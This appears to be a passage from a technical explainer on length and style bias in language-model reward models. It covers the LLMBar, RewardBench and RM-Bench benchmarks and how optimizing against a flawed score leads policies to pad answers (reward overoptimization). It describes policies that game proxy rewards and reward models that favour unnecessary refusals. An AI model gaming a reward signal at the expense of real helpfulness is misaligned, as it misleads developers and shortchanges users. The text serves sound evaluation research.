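Comparing the second rewrite with the original gives a rough measure of the side effects. If rewriting were perfect, the two would receive the same reward. In the typing-error example they differed by 2.0, the reward added by correcting the spelling. The tester should also compare their lengths, since the limb-shaking answer went from about 70 words to 115 and then to 55. The double rewrite is meant to cancel the side effects that both rewrites share, so a large difference in reward doesn't invalidate it, but does show how much the result depends on that cancelling. In a study that counts reversals, a paraphrase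 of the same length by the same rewriter gives a similar baseline.

The tester can also repeat the typing-error experiment with a side effect that is likely in the real data. If GPT-4o tends to add headings, the tester can select test answers so that the long ones usually have headings and the short ones don't, then reverse the selection. The estimated effect of length should stay about the same. If it changes, the side effects are not cancelling.

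The tester can also check the pairs with scorers whose behaviour is already known. A program that counts an answer's words should show a large effect in the length arm and almost none in the content arm. Human ratings of helpfulness should show the reverse. If people rate the longer versions as clearly more helpful, the rewriter has probably added useful content, and a reward model that agrees with them has not shown length bias.

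## Benchmark subsets that set style against substance

Researchers have published sets of answer pairs in which the worse answer is often longer or better presented, so testers do not have to create every pair themselves. On such pairs, a reward model that relies on length or formatting will choose the worse answer more than half the time.

Suppose a reward model picks the longer answer in half of all pairs, whatever the content, and judges the other half by content, getting 80 per cent of those right. In ordinary held-out data, where the better answer might be longer in 60 per cent of pairs, the model scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70 per cent. If the worse answer is always longer, it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 80 = 40 per cent. A model that guessed at random would score about 50 per cent on those pairs, so a score clearly below 50 per cent is a sign that some feature of the worse answers is raising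 their reward.

### LLMBar and Chat Hard

LLMBar, an early collection of this kind, tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows the user's instruction. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) drew 100 "natural" pairs from existing datasets, editing or discarding candidates until every pair had an objectively better answer. They built another 319 "adversarial" pairs so that the wrong answer would tend to look better.

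The largest adversarial group, Neighbor, pairs each original instruction with a similar, but not too similar, instruction from a dataset. A weak language model's answer to the original instruction serves as the correct answer, and a stronger writer's reply to the similar instruction serves as the wrong one. If the original instruction asks how to change a car tyre, for instance, the wrong answer might be an excellent guide to changing a bicycle tyre. The table gives the accuracy of two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a project on simulating human feedback. One was trained on people's labels and the other on labels from language models.

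| Group | Pairs | Wrong answer | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | From existing datasets | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | A stronger writer's reply to a similar instruction | 38.1% | 17.9% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's reply to a variant instruction by GPT-4 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an unhelpful answer that looks good | 51.1% | 59.6% |
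| Manual | 46 | Written by the researchers | 32.6% | 26.1% |

The two models averaged 38.0 and 31.1 per cent across the four adversarial groups, or about 37 and 26 per cent if every pair counts equally. The margin of error for 319 pairs is about 5 points, so both models scored well below chance. Ambiguous labels cannot explain this, because two researchers who had not written the pairs agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs they checked.

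The low scores do not show that length was the cause, because a wrong answer could look better through its tone or layout without being longer. The researchers also ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each adversarial pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. A reward model that makes the same mistakes as ChatGPT will therefore do badly on the remaining pairs, whatever causes those mistakes.

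Language models acting as judges had similar trouble. GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.1 per cent of adversarial comparisons with a simple prompt and 80.8 per cent when the prompt included rules such as giving priority to the instruction. When it also had to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy fell from 80.8 to 76.6 per cent. Zeng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often favoured the answer that looked better more strongly in its written reasoning.

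*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) combines all of LLMBar with 37 pairs from MT Bench in a 456-pair section called Chat Hard. Many pairs in its ordinary Chat section compare a response from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model. The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9 per cent on Chat and 57.2 per cent on Chat Hard. Its score on the 319 adversarial pairs in Chat Hard, calculated from the group scores, was 42.6 per cent, which is below chance. Its 91 per cent on the natural pairs raised the overall Chat Hard score. ArmoRM, the best openly available reward model at the time, scored 76.8 per cent on Chat Hard and about 70.5 per cent on the adversarial pairs.

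RewardBench's preferred answers are also, by design, about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. In one group of 95 Chat pairs, the two language models being compared wrote answers of the same average length, and more than ten reward models still scored above 90 per cent. This shows that these reward models could pick out the stronger language model's answers without much help from length, but they may have used some other difference in style.

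### RM-Bench

If a strong model writes the better answers and a weak model writes the worse ones, a reward model can succeed by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *RM-Bench* by having GPT-4o write both answers to most prompts. For chat questions, they gave it 23 examples of corrupted sentences and had it insert a factual error into a correct answer. People then checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety items compare either a helpful reply with an unnecessary refusal, or a refusal with a harmful reply from an uncensored model.

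GPT-4o's answers were usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three incorrect answers, which make nine pairs to compare, and guessing would get 50 per cent right on average. The paper's statistics list 1,327 prompts (529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat), although its text gives 183 for chat.

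One prompt is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The concise correct answer describes a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition, in which a cat is both alive and dead until observed. The incorrect answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The bracketed rewards in the table are invented, and a win means the correct answer scored higher.

| | Incorrect, concise (4.4) | Incorrect, detailed (4.7) | Incorrect, formatted (5.0) |
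|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (4.5) | Win (normal) | Loss (hard) | Loss (hard) |
| Correct, detailed (4.9) | Win (easy) | Win (normal) | Loss (hard) |
| Correct, formatted (5.2) | Win (easy) | Win (easy) | Win (normal) |

To score the whole benchmark, the tester fills each cell with an accuracy over many prompts. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy when the correct answer has style *i* and the incorrect one has style *j*, with concise as 1, detailed as 2 and formatted as 3, then

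$$\text{Easy}=\frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3},\qquad \text{Normal}=\frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3},\qquad \text{Hard}=\frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

In the example, the reward model scores 100 per cent in the easy and normal categories and zero in the hard one, for an average of 67 per cent. It rates the correct answer higher when both answers have the same style, and otherwise rates the more elaborate answer higher. A model that was unaffected by style and rated the correct answer higher two-thirds of the time would have the same average, but would score 67 per cent in all three categories. A model that responded only to style would average 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

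Liu and colleagues give three real rewards for a similar item. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement", and 4.66 to the incorrect sentence with an extra clause at the end. The correct sentence barely won at equal length and lost clearly to the longer one. (A physicist might object to the item, because the cat's fate is linked to an atom's, which is a form of entanglement. The "incorrect" answer is arguably incomplete and not false.)

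The table shows four of the original results from 2024, in per cent. The last column subtracts the hard score from the easy score.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | +42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | +24.9 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 | +56.2 |
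| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | −11.9 |

The model with the highest average had a hard score below chance. That hard score is an average over four domains, and the safety items raised it. On the hard comparisons, the model was right only 28.4 per cent of the time in mathematics and 30.7 per cent in code. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had almost equal averages, but one strongly favoured elaborate answers and the other somewhat favoured plain, concise ones.

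SOLAR is a chat model, so its reward comes from the probability it assigns to an answer. Testers normally compare this with the probability under an earlier version of the model. Without that comparison, the reward is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which are all negative, so every extra token lowers it. Lambert and colleagues describe this length penalty, which may explain SOLAR's results if Liu and colleagues had no earlier version to use for comparison.

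The most useful hard comparison for testing length bias is the concise correct answer against the detailed incorrect one, since both are plain text. The other two hard comparisons also involve formatting. The severity of the length test also depends on the domain. In chat, the detailed incorrect answers average 406 tokens, about ten times as long as the concise correct ones (40), but in code the averages are 623 and 503. Because GPT-4o made the concise answers by summarizing, a long incorrect answer contains extra true information as well as an error. A reward model that prefers it may be overvaluing that information rather than length itself.

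The HelpSteer2 team had suggested that scoring correctness and verbosity separately might solve the problem. RM-Bench also provides evidence on this from Nemotron-340B-Reward, which gives both scores. If the approach worked, the model's correctness scores would distinguish right answers from wrong ones regardless of length. Liu and colleagues found that they did so clearly only on the safety items. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

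### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. It takes about 70 per cent of them from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, so that developers are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, so guessing at random would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

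How much harder the larger choice set makes the test depends on how a model's errors are distributed. A reward model that scores the correct answer above each incorrect one 80 per cent of the time could get anywhere from 40 per cent of the items right, if its errors never fall on the same item, to 80 per cent, if they always do. A shortcut also has more chances to cause an error, because one long, polished incorrect answer among the three is enough.

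The 495 Focus items follow LLMBar's method. A language model slightly alters each prompt, and answers to the altered prompt serve as incorrect answers to the original. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the incorrect answers discuss the effects on international relations, environmental damage and changes in public opinion. The method doesn't require the off-topic answers to be longer or better formatted than the correct one. A high Focus score therefore shows that a reward model can pick the answer that addresses the question, which a word count cannot do, but not that it would still do so if the off-topic answers were much longer.

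The remaining domain, Ties, has 102 prompts with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." One part of the score depends on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and the other on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. If "red", "green" and "indigo" score 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5 and "brown" scores 1.5, the model passes both parts. If "red" scored 4.5 instead, every correct answer would still beat "brown", but the model would fail the second part because scores would vary more among correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones. The second part resembles a test for length bias, and Ties items could test for that bias directly if the correct answers varied in length and the incorrect ones matched those lengths.

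Reward models that led the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. In the revised paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1 per cent, and Fein and colleagues still named it as the leader in 2026. Its scores ranged from 66.3 per cent on following precise instructions to 98.4 per cent on Focus, so the Focus items, which are modelled on LLMBar, are hardly difficult for it any more.

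Average scores on these benchmarks rank reward models in nearly the same order. Across 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, the RM-Bench average correlated .98 with the average on the first RewardBench and .96 with that on RewardBench 2. The models varied widely in quality, which tends to produce high correlations. Still, by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the RM-Bench average is poor evidence of resistance to style in particular, because it agrees so closely with benchmarks that don't systematically vary style. That evidence has to come from RM-Bench's separate easy and hard scores.

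### Reward models that penalize length

If the worse answer in a subset is always longer, a reward model could score 100 per cent by always preferring the shorter answer. A model with a strong bias against length could therefore look unusually good at judging substance. To detect that bias, the tester also needs pairs in which the correct answer is longer.

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, described earlier, includes such pairs, because each reward model compared an incorrect solution with both a concise and a verbose correct one. All five reward models showed a statistically significant length bias. DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was verbose, while the four newer models, including the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2, did worse. Even the best of those four scored the wrong solution higher on about 29 per cent of the problems when the correct one was verbose.

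The researchers attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the models without the curation. Some of the verbose solutions may also have deserved lower scores. A small language model asked to expand a 171-word solution to 477 words can introduce confusion or mistakes, and only the shorter version's answer had passed an explicit check. Poor rewriting cannot be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa scored the same verbose solutions above the short ones. A tester could measure its contribution by having people check the verbose solutions for errors, then comparing the models only on the sound ones.

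A correlation between length and reward would not have revealed the reversal. On RewardBench 2, that rank correlation was 0.611 for DeBERTa and 0.267 for the leading Skywork model. A developer who saw only the Skywork figure would conclude that the model had a mild preference for long answers. Subtracting reward for each extra word would then make the model even more likely to score a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one.

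RM-Bench would call a comparison between a verbose correct solution and a shorter incorrect one "easy". It is easy only for a model that favours length, and it was the harder of the two comparisons for the newer models. Fein and colleagues did not include the opposite case, a concise correct solution paired with a lengthened incorrect one. A complete test would use short and long versions of both solutions, as RM-Bench does, and report all four comparisons.

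### The limits of a high score

All these collections use correctness or compliance as a proxy for helpfulness. The better answer follows the instruction, gets the facts right, solves the problem or handles a risky request properly. Zeng and colleagues chose such a standard because human annotators had agreed only 63 to 66 per cent of the time on broader preference data. However, it makes the test narrower. For RM-Bench's chat items, Liu and colleagues removed 286 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts because they were unrelated to factual knowledge. A reward model could do well on the rest and still be unable to tell useful advice about a difficult conversation from empty reassurance, or to choose the more useful of two correct explanations.

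The designers also have to choose in advance which shortcuts to test. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, but a reward model that ignores both may rely on something else. Liu and colleagues found a reward model that strongly preferred code with no explanation, a preference their benchmark doesn't test. They suggest that stock phrases such as "think step by step" might also raise rewards. A good hard score is therefore evidence against the reward measuring length or formatting, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

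Developers can also train towards a subset once it is public, sometimes just by choosing their data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model on two preference collections. One was Skywork, which its makers had curated to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. The model trained on Skywork scored 93.7 per cent on Focus, the subset descended from LLMBar, while the other model scored 71.3 per cent. On Factuality, the Skywork model scored 62.9 per cent and the other 74.3 per cent. Focus scores alone would have made the Skywork model look much better, although it was worse at detecting false statements.

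Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the models they had trained themselves, which could mean that the other developers had tuned their models to the first version. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its judging method on 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains and tests it on the remaining cases. The test cases are separate, but they were constructed in the same way as the development cases, so the method can still benefit from peculiarities of that construction. A high benchmark score also does not guarantee that training with a reward model will produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between benchmark score and policy performance among top models.

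A tester can reduce the risk of training towards the subset by writing a small private set of answer pairs after the reward model is finished. The set should use new prompts from the intended users, including requests for advice and editing, and people should confirm which answer in each pair is more helpful. The better answer should be longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, and the tester should report results for the two halves separately.

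## What an optimizer does with a helpfulness score

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still be a bad target for optimization, because optimization selects for answers that the model overrates. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a feature that wrongly gives it a higher score than any good answer. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs include such an answer, so held-out accuracy barely drops. But a developer who samples 200 answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick an overrated answer about 87 per cent of the time.

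Lamparth and colleagues distinguish between the fixed prompts and answers that testers use to evaluate a reward model (the audit distribution) and the answers a policy writes after training (the policy-induced distribution). The tests described so far all use an audit distribution, but a developer who trains a policy on a "helpfulness" score relies on that score for the policy-induced distribution.

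### Best-of-N and KL-penalized training

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose a language model gives the padded leap-year answer on 20 per cent of attempts and the short one on the rest. If the reward model scores the padded answer higher by any margin, best-of-N will return it 59 per cent of the time when N is 4 and 97 per cent when N is 16.

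Training changes the policy itself. The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting version, called the reference policy, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy π has moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when both policies give every answer the same probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses it to measure best-of-N sampling, where it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.6 for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

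KL-penalized training looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by *e*^(reward/β), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the leap-year example, the short answer has a reward of 1.0 and the padded one 2.2. With β at 1, training raises the share of padded answers from 20 to about 45 per cent.

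Doubling both rewards, to 2.0 and 4.4, preserves the ranking but raises the share of padded answers to about 73 per cent. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models that agree on the order of every pair can therefore produce different policies. The training labels restrict the scale of the rewards, but held-out accuracy does not reflect that scale. Best-of-N sampling would select the same answers with either set of rewards.

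### A worked model

A small model shows how a score can reward helpful content and still make answers worse. Suppose answers differ in only two ways, their helpful content *h* and their length *L*. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 in the reference policy's answers, and they are independent. The standard deviation is 0.5 for content and 2 for length. If one unit of length is 50 words, a typical answer is within about 100 words of the average. The reward *R* and the true value *V* to the user are

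$$R = h + 0.3L, \qquad V = h - 0.05L^2$$

Users value content and are slightly worse off when an answer is much too short or much too long. The reward model scores content correctly but also adds reward for every extra word. Its accuracy on the reference policy's answers would be respectable. It would rank the better of two answers higher about 72 per cent of the time, roughly the accuracy that Singhal and colleagues' model achieved on Stack. The correlation between reward and length would be .77, close to their figure for WebGPT.

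When the reward is a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed features, the KL-penalized optimum has a simple effect. It shifts each feature's mean by the feature's weight times its variance, divided by β, and leaves the spread unchanged. The mean of *h* rises by 1 × 0.5² / β, or 0.25/β, and the mean of *L* by 0.3 × 2² / β, or 1.2/β. The change in true value is then

$$\Delta V = \frac{0.25}{\beta} - 0.05\left(\frac{1.2}{\beta}\right)^2$$

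| β | Rise in content | Rise in length | Rise in reward | Change in true value | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.61 | +0.18 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.22 | +0.21 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.0 | 3.05 | −0.55 | 35% |

At β = 0.5, answers are 120 words longer on average than before training, and users are better off. At β = 0.2, answers contain much more helpful content but are 300 words longer, and users are worse off than before training. A developer who watched only the reward would choose the β = 0.2 policy. True value peaks when β is about 0.58 and falls below its starting point when β is under about 0.29.

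The last column shows why the earlier tests did not reveal the problem. The reward model never changes, but its accuracy falls because the policy now writes answers that are already too long, and the model still scores the longer of two answers higher. As 1/β grows, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and true value in the current policy's answers. Increasing 1/β therefore helps only while that policy's higher-scoring answers tend to be better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the same decline in a simulation that uses points in a plane instead of answers. The reward model ranked the first policy's choices accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and true reward rose at first, then fell.

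Best-of-N follows a similar pattern in the worked model. Choosing the best of 8 answers raises true value by about 0.29, while choosing the best of 1,000 lowers it by about 0.10.

Length has less than a third of the weight that content has in this reward, yet it accounts for 59 per cent of the reward gained in training because the policy's answers vary four times as much in length as in content. The optimization pressure on a feature depends on its weight times the variation available. If the standard deviation of length in the reference policy's answers were 0.5 instead of 2, the same reward model with β at 0.2 would raise true value by about 1.24. Testing the reward model alone therefore cannot establish that it is safe to train on.

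The model leaves out a good deal. In real answers, content and length usually go together, so rewarding one also increases the other. The reward may also level off for very long answers, as in the curve Zhao and colleagues fitted, which would limit how far length drifts.

### Overoptimization

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime where increasing the score further reduces the true reward. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

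In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90 per cent of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. With both best-of-N and PPO, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization increased.

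Two simple formulas fitted the curves. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the proxy and the method, the gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The term with *a* describes the initial gain and the term with *b* the later loss. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted results up to N = 60,000. The worked model also follows this formula, with *a* about 0.45 and *b* about 0.24. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly learned anything.

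Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the reference policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. The worked model behaves the same way, because β determines how far the policy moves but not the mix of content and length.

They use answer length to illustrate two ways a proxy can fail. In one, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length without limit, although at some point extra length stops helping. In the other, length correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. They had also seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Their curves don't measure how often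 that happens, because they used the gold model as the standard. If the gold model scored padded answers higher, those answers would count as successes.

Policies trained without a separate reward model can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the standard and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length.

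### PPO on "helpfulness" rewards

In the worked model, length's share of the gain can be calculated directly. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues estimated it for real policies, 7-billion-parameter models trained with PPO against their WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models. They grouped the answers written before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured how much the average reward rose within each band. The average of these rises, weighted by the number of answers in each band, estimates the gain that did not come from longer answers.

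| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain in the "helpfulness" score came with longer answers. The exact figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bands contained both. The researchers repeated the experiment with the KL penalty tripled, which reduced the average WebGPT answer after training to 120 tokens. In that run, the share of the gain that occurred within length bands was 15 per cent on WebGPT, 57 per cent on Stack and 19 per cent on RLCD. Stack's higher share may partly reflect a limit on answer length, since its answers were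 already close to the limit before training.

These shares show how much of the gain came with extra length, which includes any reward for useful content that the longer answers added.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained policies on a reward that depended only on length. The reward was highest for answers of a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD) and lower for shorter or longer ones. OpenAI language models, used in place of human annotators, then compared each policy's answers with the reference policy's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

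| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| Longest of 8 reference answers | 48 | 57 | 52 |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the first two rows are practically the same. The learned rewards were trained on thousands of judgements about which answer was better, but on this test the policies trained with them did no better than those trained with a target word count.

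The simulated annotators may have a length bias of their own, as the researchers warn, but that could explain only part of the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight reference answers were longer on average than those from the length-only policy, but they did considerably worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive text is unlikely under the reference policy and so increases the penalty, so adding description may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty, answers on those two datasets grew to more than 160 tokens but won only about half the time, which fits this suggestion.

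If length-only training added useful description, the policies may have become more helpful even though their reward measured only length. A rise in judged quality after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward measures helpfulness. A developer can test this by training a second policy on length alone and checking whether the policy trained on the "helpfulness" reward does better.

### Training reinforces what the policy already writes

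The formula for the KL-penalized optimum covers every possible answer, but training reaches some answers much sooner than others. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that PPO trains on answers that the current policy generates, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model, trains on a fixed set collected beforehand. PPO raises the probability of sampled answers that score above the policy's average and lowers that of answers that score below it. It cannot directly reinforce an answer that the policy never generates.

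Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this in a simplified setting with one prompt and a list of unrelated answers. The policy gives each answer a number, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. During training, the logit of answer *y* changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\left[R(y)-\bar{R}\right]$$

where the bar marks the policy's current average reward. Suppose the policy pads its answer 20 per cent of the time and padding scores 0.5 above average. An unusually clear short answer would score 2 above average, but the policy writes it once in a thousand attempts. The padded answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the clear answer's at 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Padding grows 50 times as fast, although the reward model correctly prefers the clear answer.

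As padding becomes more common, the average reward rises and the clear answer can become even rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall on a likely but mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. They saw similar behavior in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt set two constraints, such as starting with a verb, and the model received half the reward for meeting one of them. When one constraint was much easier at first, the model sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding the model only when it met both constraints could lead it to learn both.

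An error in the reward matters little if it affects only answers that the policy hardly ever writes. Shang and colleagues prove this for a limited amount of training, and the answers must be rarer for the guarantee to hold over longer training. For example, a reward model might give a very high score to a strange string of symbols without affecting training. But nearly every policy writes both longer and shorter answers to the same prompt (the large variation in *L* in the worked model), so PPO can start reinforcing a preference for length from the first batch.

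### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Running PPO with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers hope to choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. This often works for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of .87 with how well the chosen answers did.

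Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-N with PPO in a synthetic experiment. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of .75 with the policy's true gain under best-of-N and .61 under PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. The true score declined clearly for some combinations as optimization continued, but hardly dropped for others.

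The pairs that best predicted success under best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one. Under PPO, which moved the policy further, the most predictive pairs compared one of the best answers with a middling one. A benchmark of ordinary answers may therefore barely test the part of the quality range that training reaches.

The link between accuracy and PPO results is even weaker when the reward models are more varied. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that benchmark scores roughly identified the poor ones. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies. They report that Ivison and colleagues also found, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, that reward models that differed in accuracy performed similarly well in PPO.

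Some high-scoring reward models did much worse. Results dropped when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own policy and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores covered a wide range. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the rise in "true" reward stayed below .4 and was sometimes negative. As in the other synthetic studies, "true" reward came from another reward model, here ArmoRM. The researchers also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answers all score below the policy's average, since training would not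 reinforce those answers anyway. This version usually predicted the rise better, but its correlation also stayed below .4. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead of ArmoRM.

The difference between .61 and less than .4 probably reflects how the reward models varied. Those that Wen and colleagues compared had the same base model and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, so accuracy captured most of the difference between them. Reward models from different sources also differ in the size of their reward gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure. According to Shang and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that training makes slow progress when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them accurately. In the worked model, the rise in reward is exactly the variance of the reward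 divided by β. A reward model that separates answers sharply by length would therefore train a policy quickly, though partly in the wrong direction.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's weaknesses, predict the trained policy's performance better than average scores do. This is another reason to look at RM-Bench's hard score separately. But these studies concern performance in general, and most tasks in the best-of-N comparison have checkable answers, so padding does little to lower the score. None of the studies shows how well any particular length-bias test predicts the amount of padding after training.

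### When light optimization helps

Training on an imperfect score often improves answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. In Malik and colleagues' study, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and the best policy after PPO averaged more than the 60.3 scored by a comparable model trained with DPO. Even the WebGPT policy, whose reward gain came almost entirely with longer answers, won 58 per cent of its simulated comparisons. Someone who uses a length-biased reward model to choose among eight answers, or to train briefly with a strong KL penalty, may well give users better answers.

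This supports using the score lightly, but is a weaker reason for calling it a measure of helpfulness. Suppose that in the worked model the ideal answer is two units (100 words) longer than the reference average, so that true value is *h* − 0.05(*L* − 2)². A reward of 0.3*L*, which depends only on length, would then raise true value by about 0.17 at β = 1. Something similar may have happened in the RLCD experiment, where the reference answers averaged only 59 tokens. A policy that starts with terse answers can improve under almost any reward that favours length, but a developer who keeps training because the "helpfulness" score is still rising will pass the point where extra words stop helping.

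Nobody can find that point from the reward, because the reward keeps rising past it. The results above understate the risk for a developer who cannot find that point, because Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy. They could identify that version only by testing the policies on the tasks themselves.

Human judgement of the finished policy is a better guide, but it can repeat the reward model's errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that reward models learn from human approval, so training and evaluation are likely to fail in the same ways if human approval is also used to evaluate the policy. If the original labellers favoured padding, new raters may too. The paper adds that the policy's quality also depends on the algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation,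 so a bad policy does not prove that the reward model was at fault.

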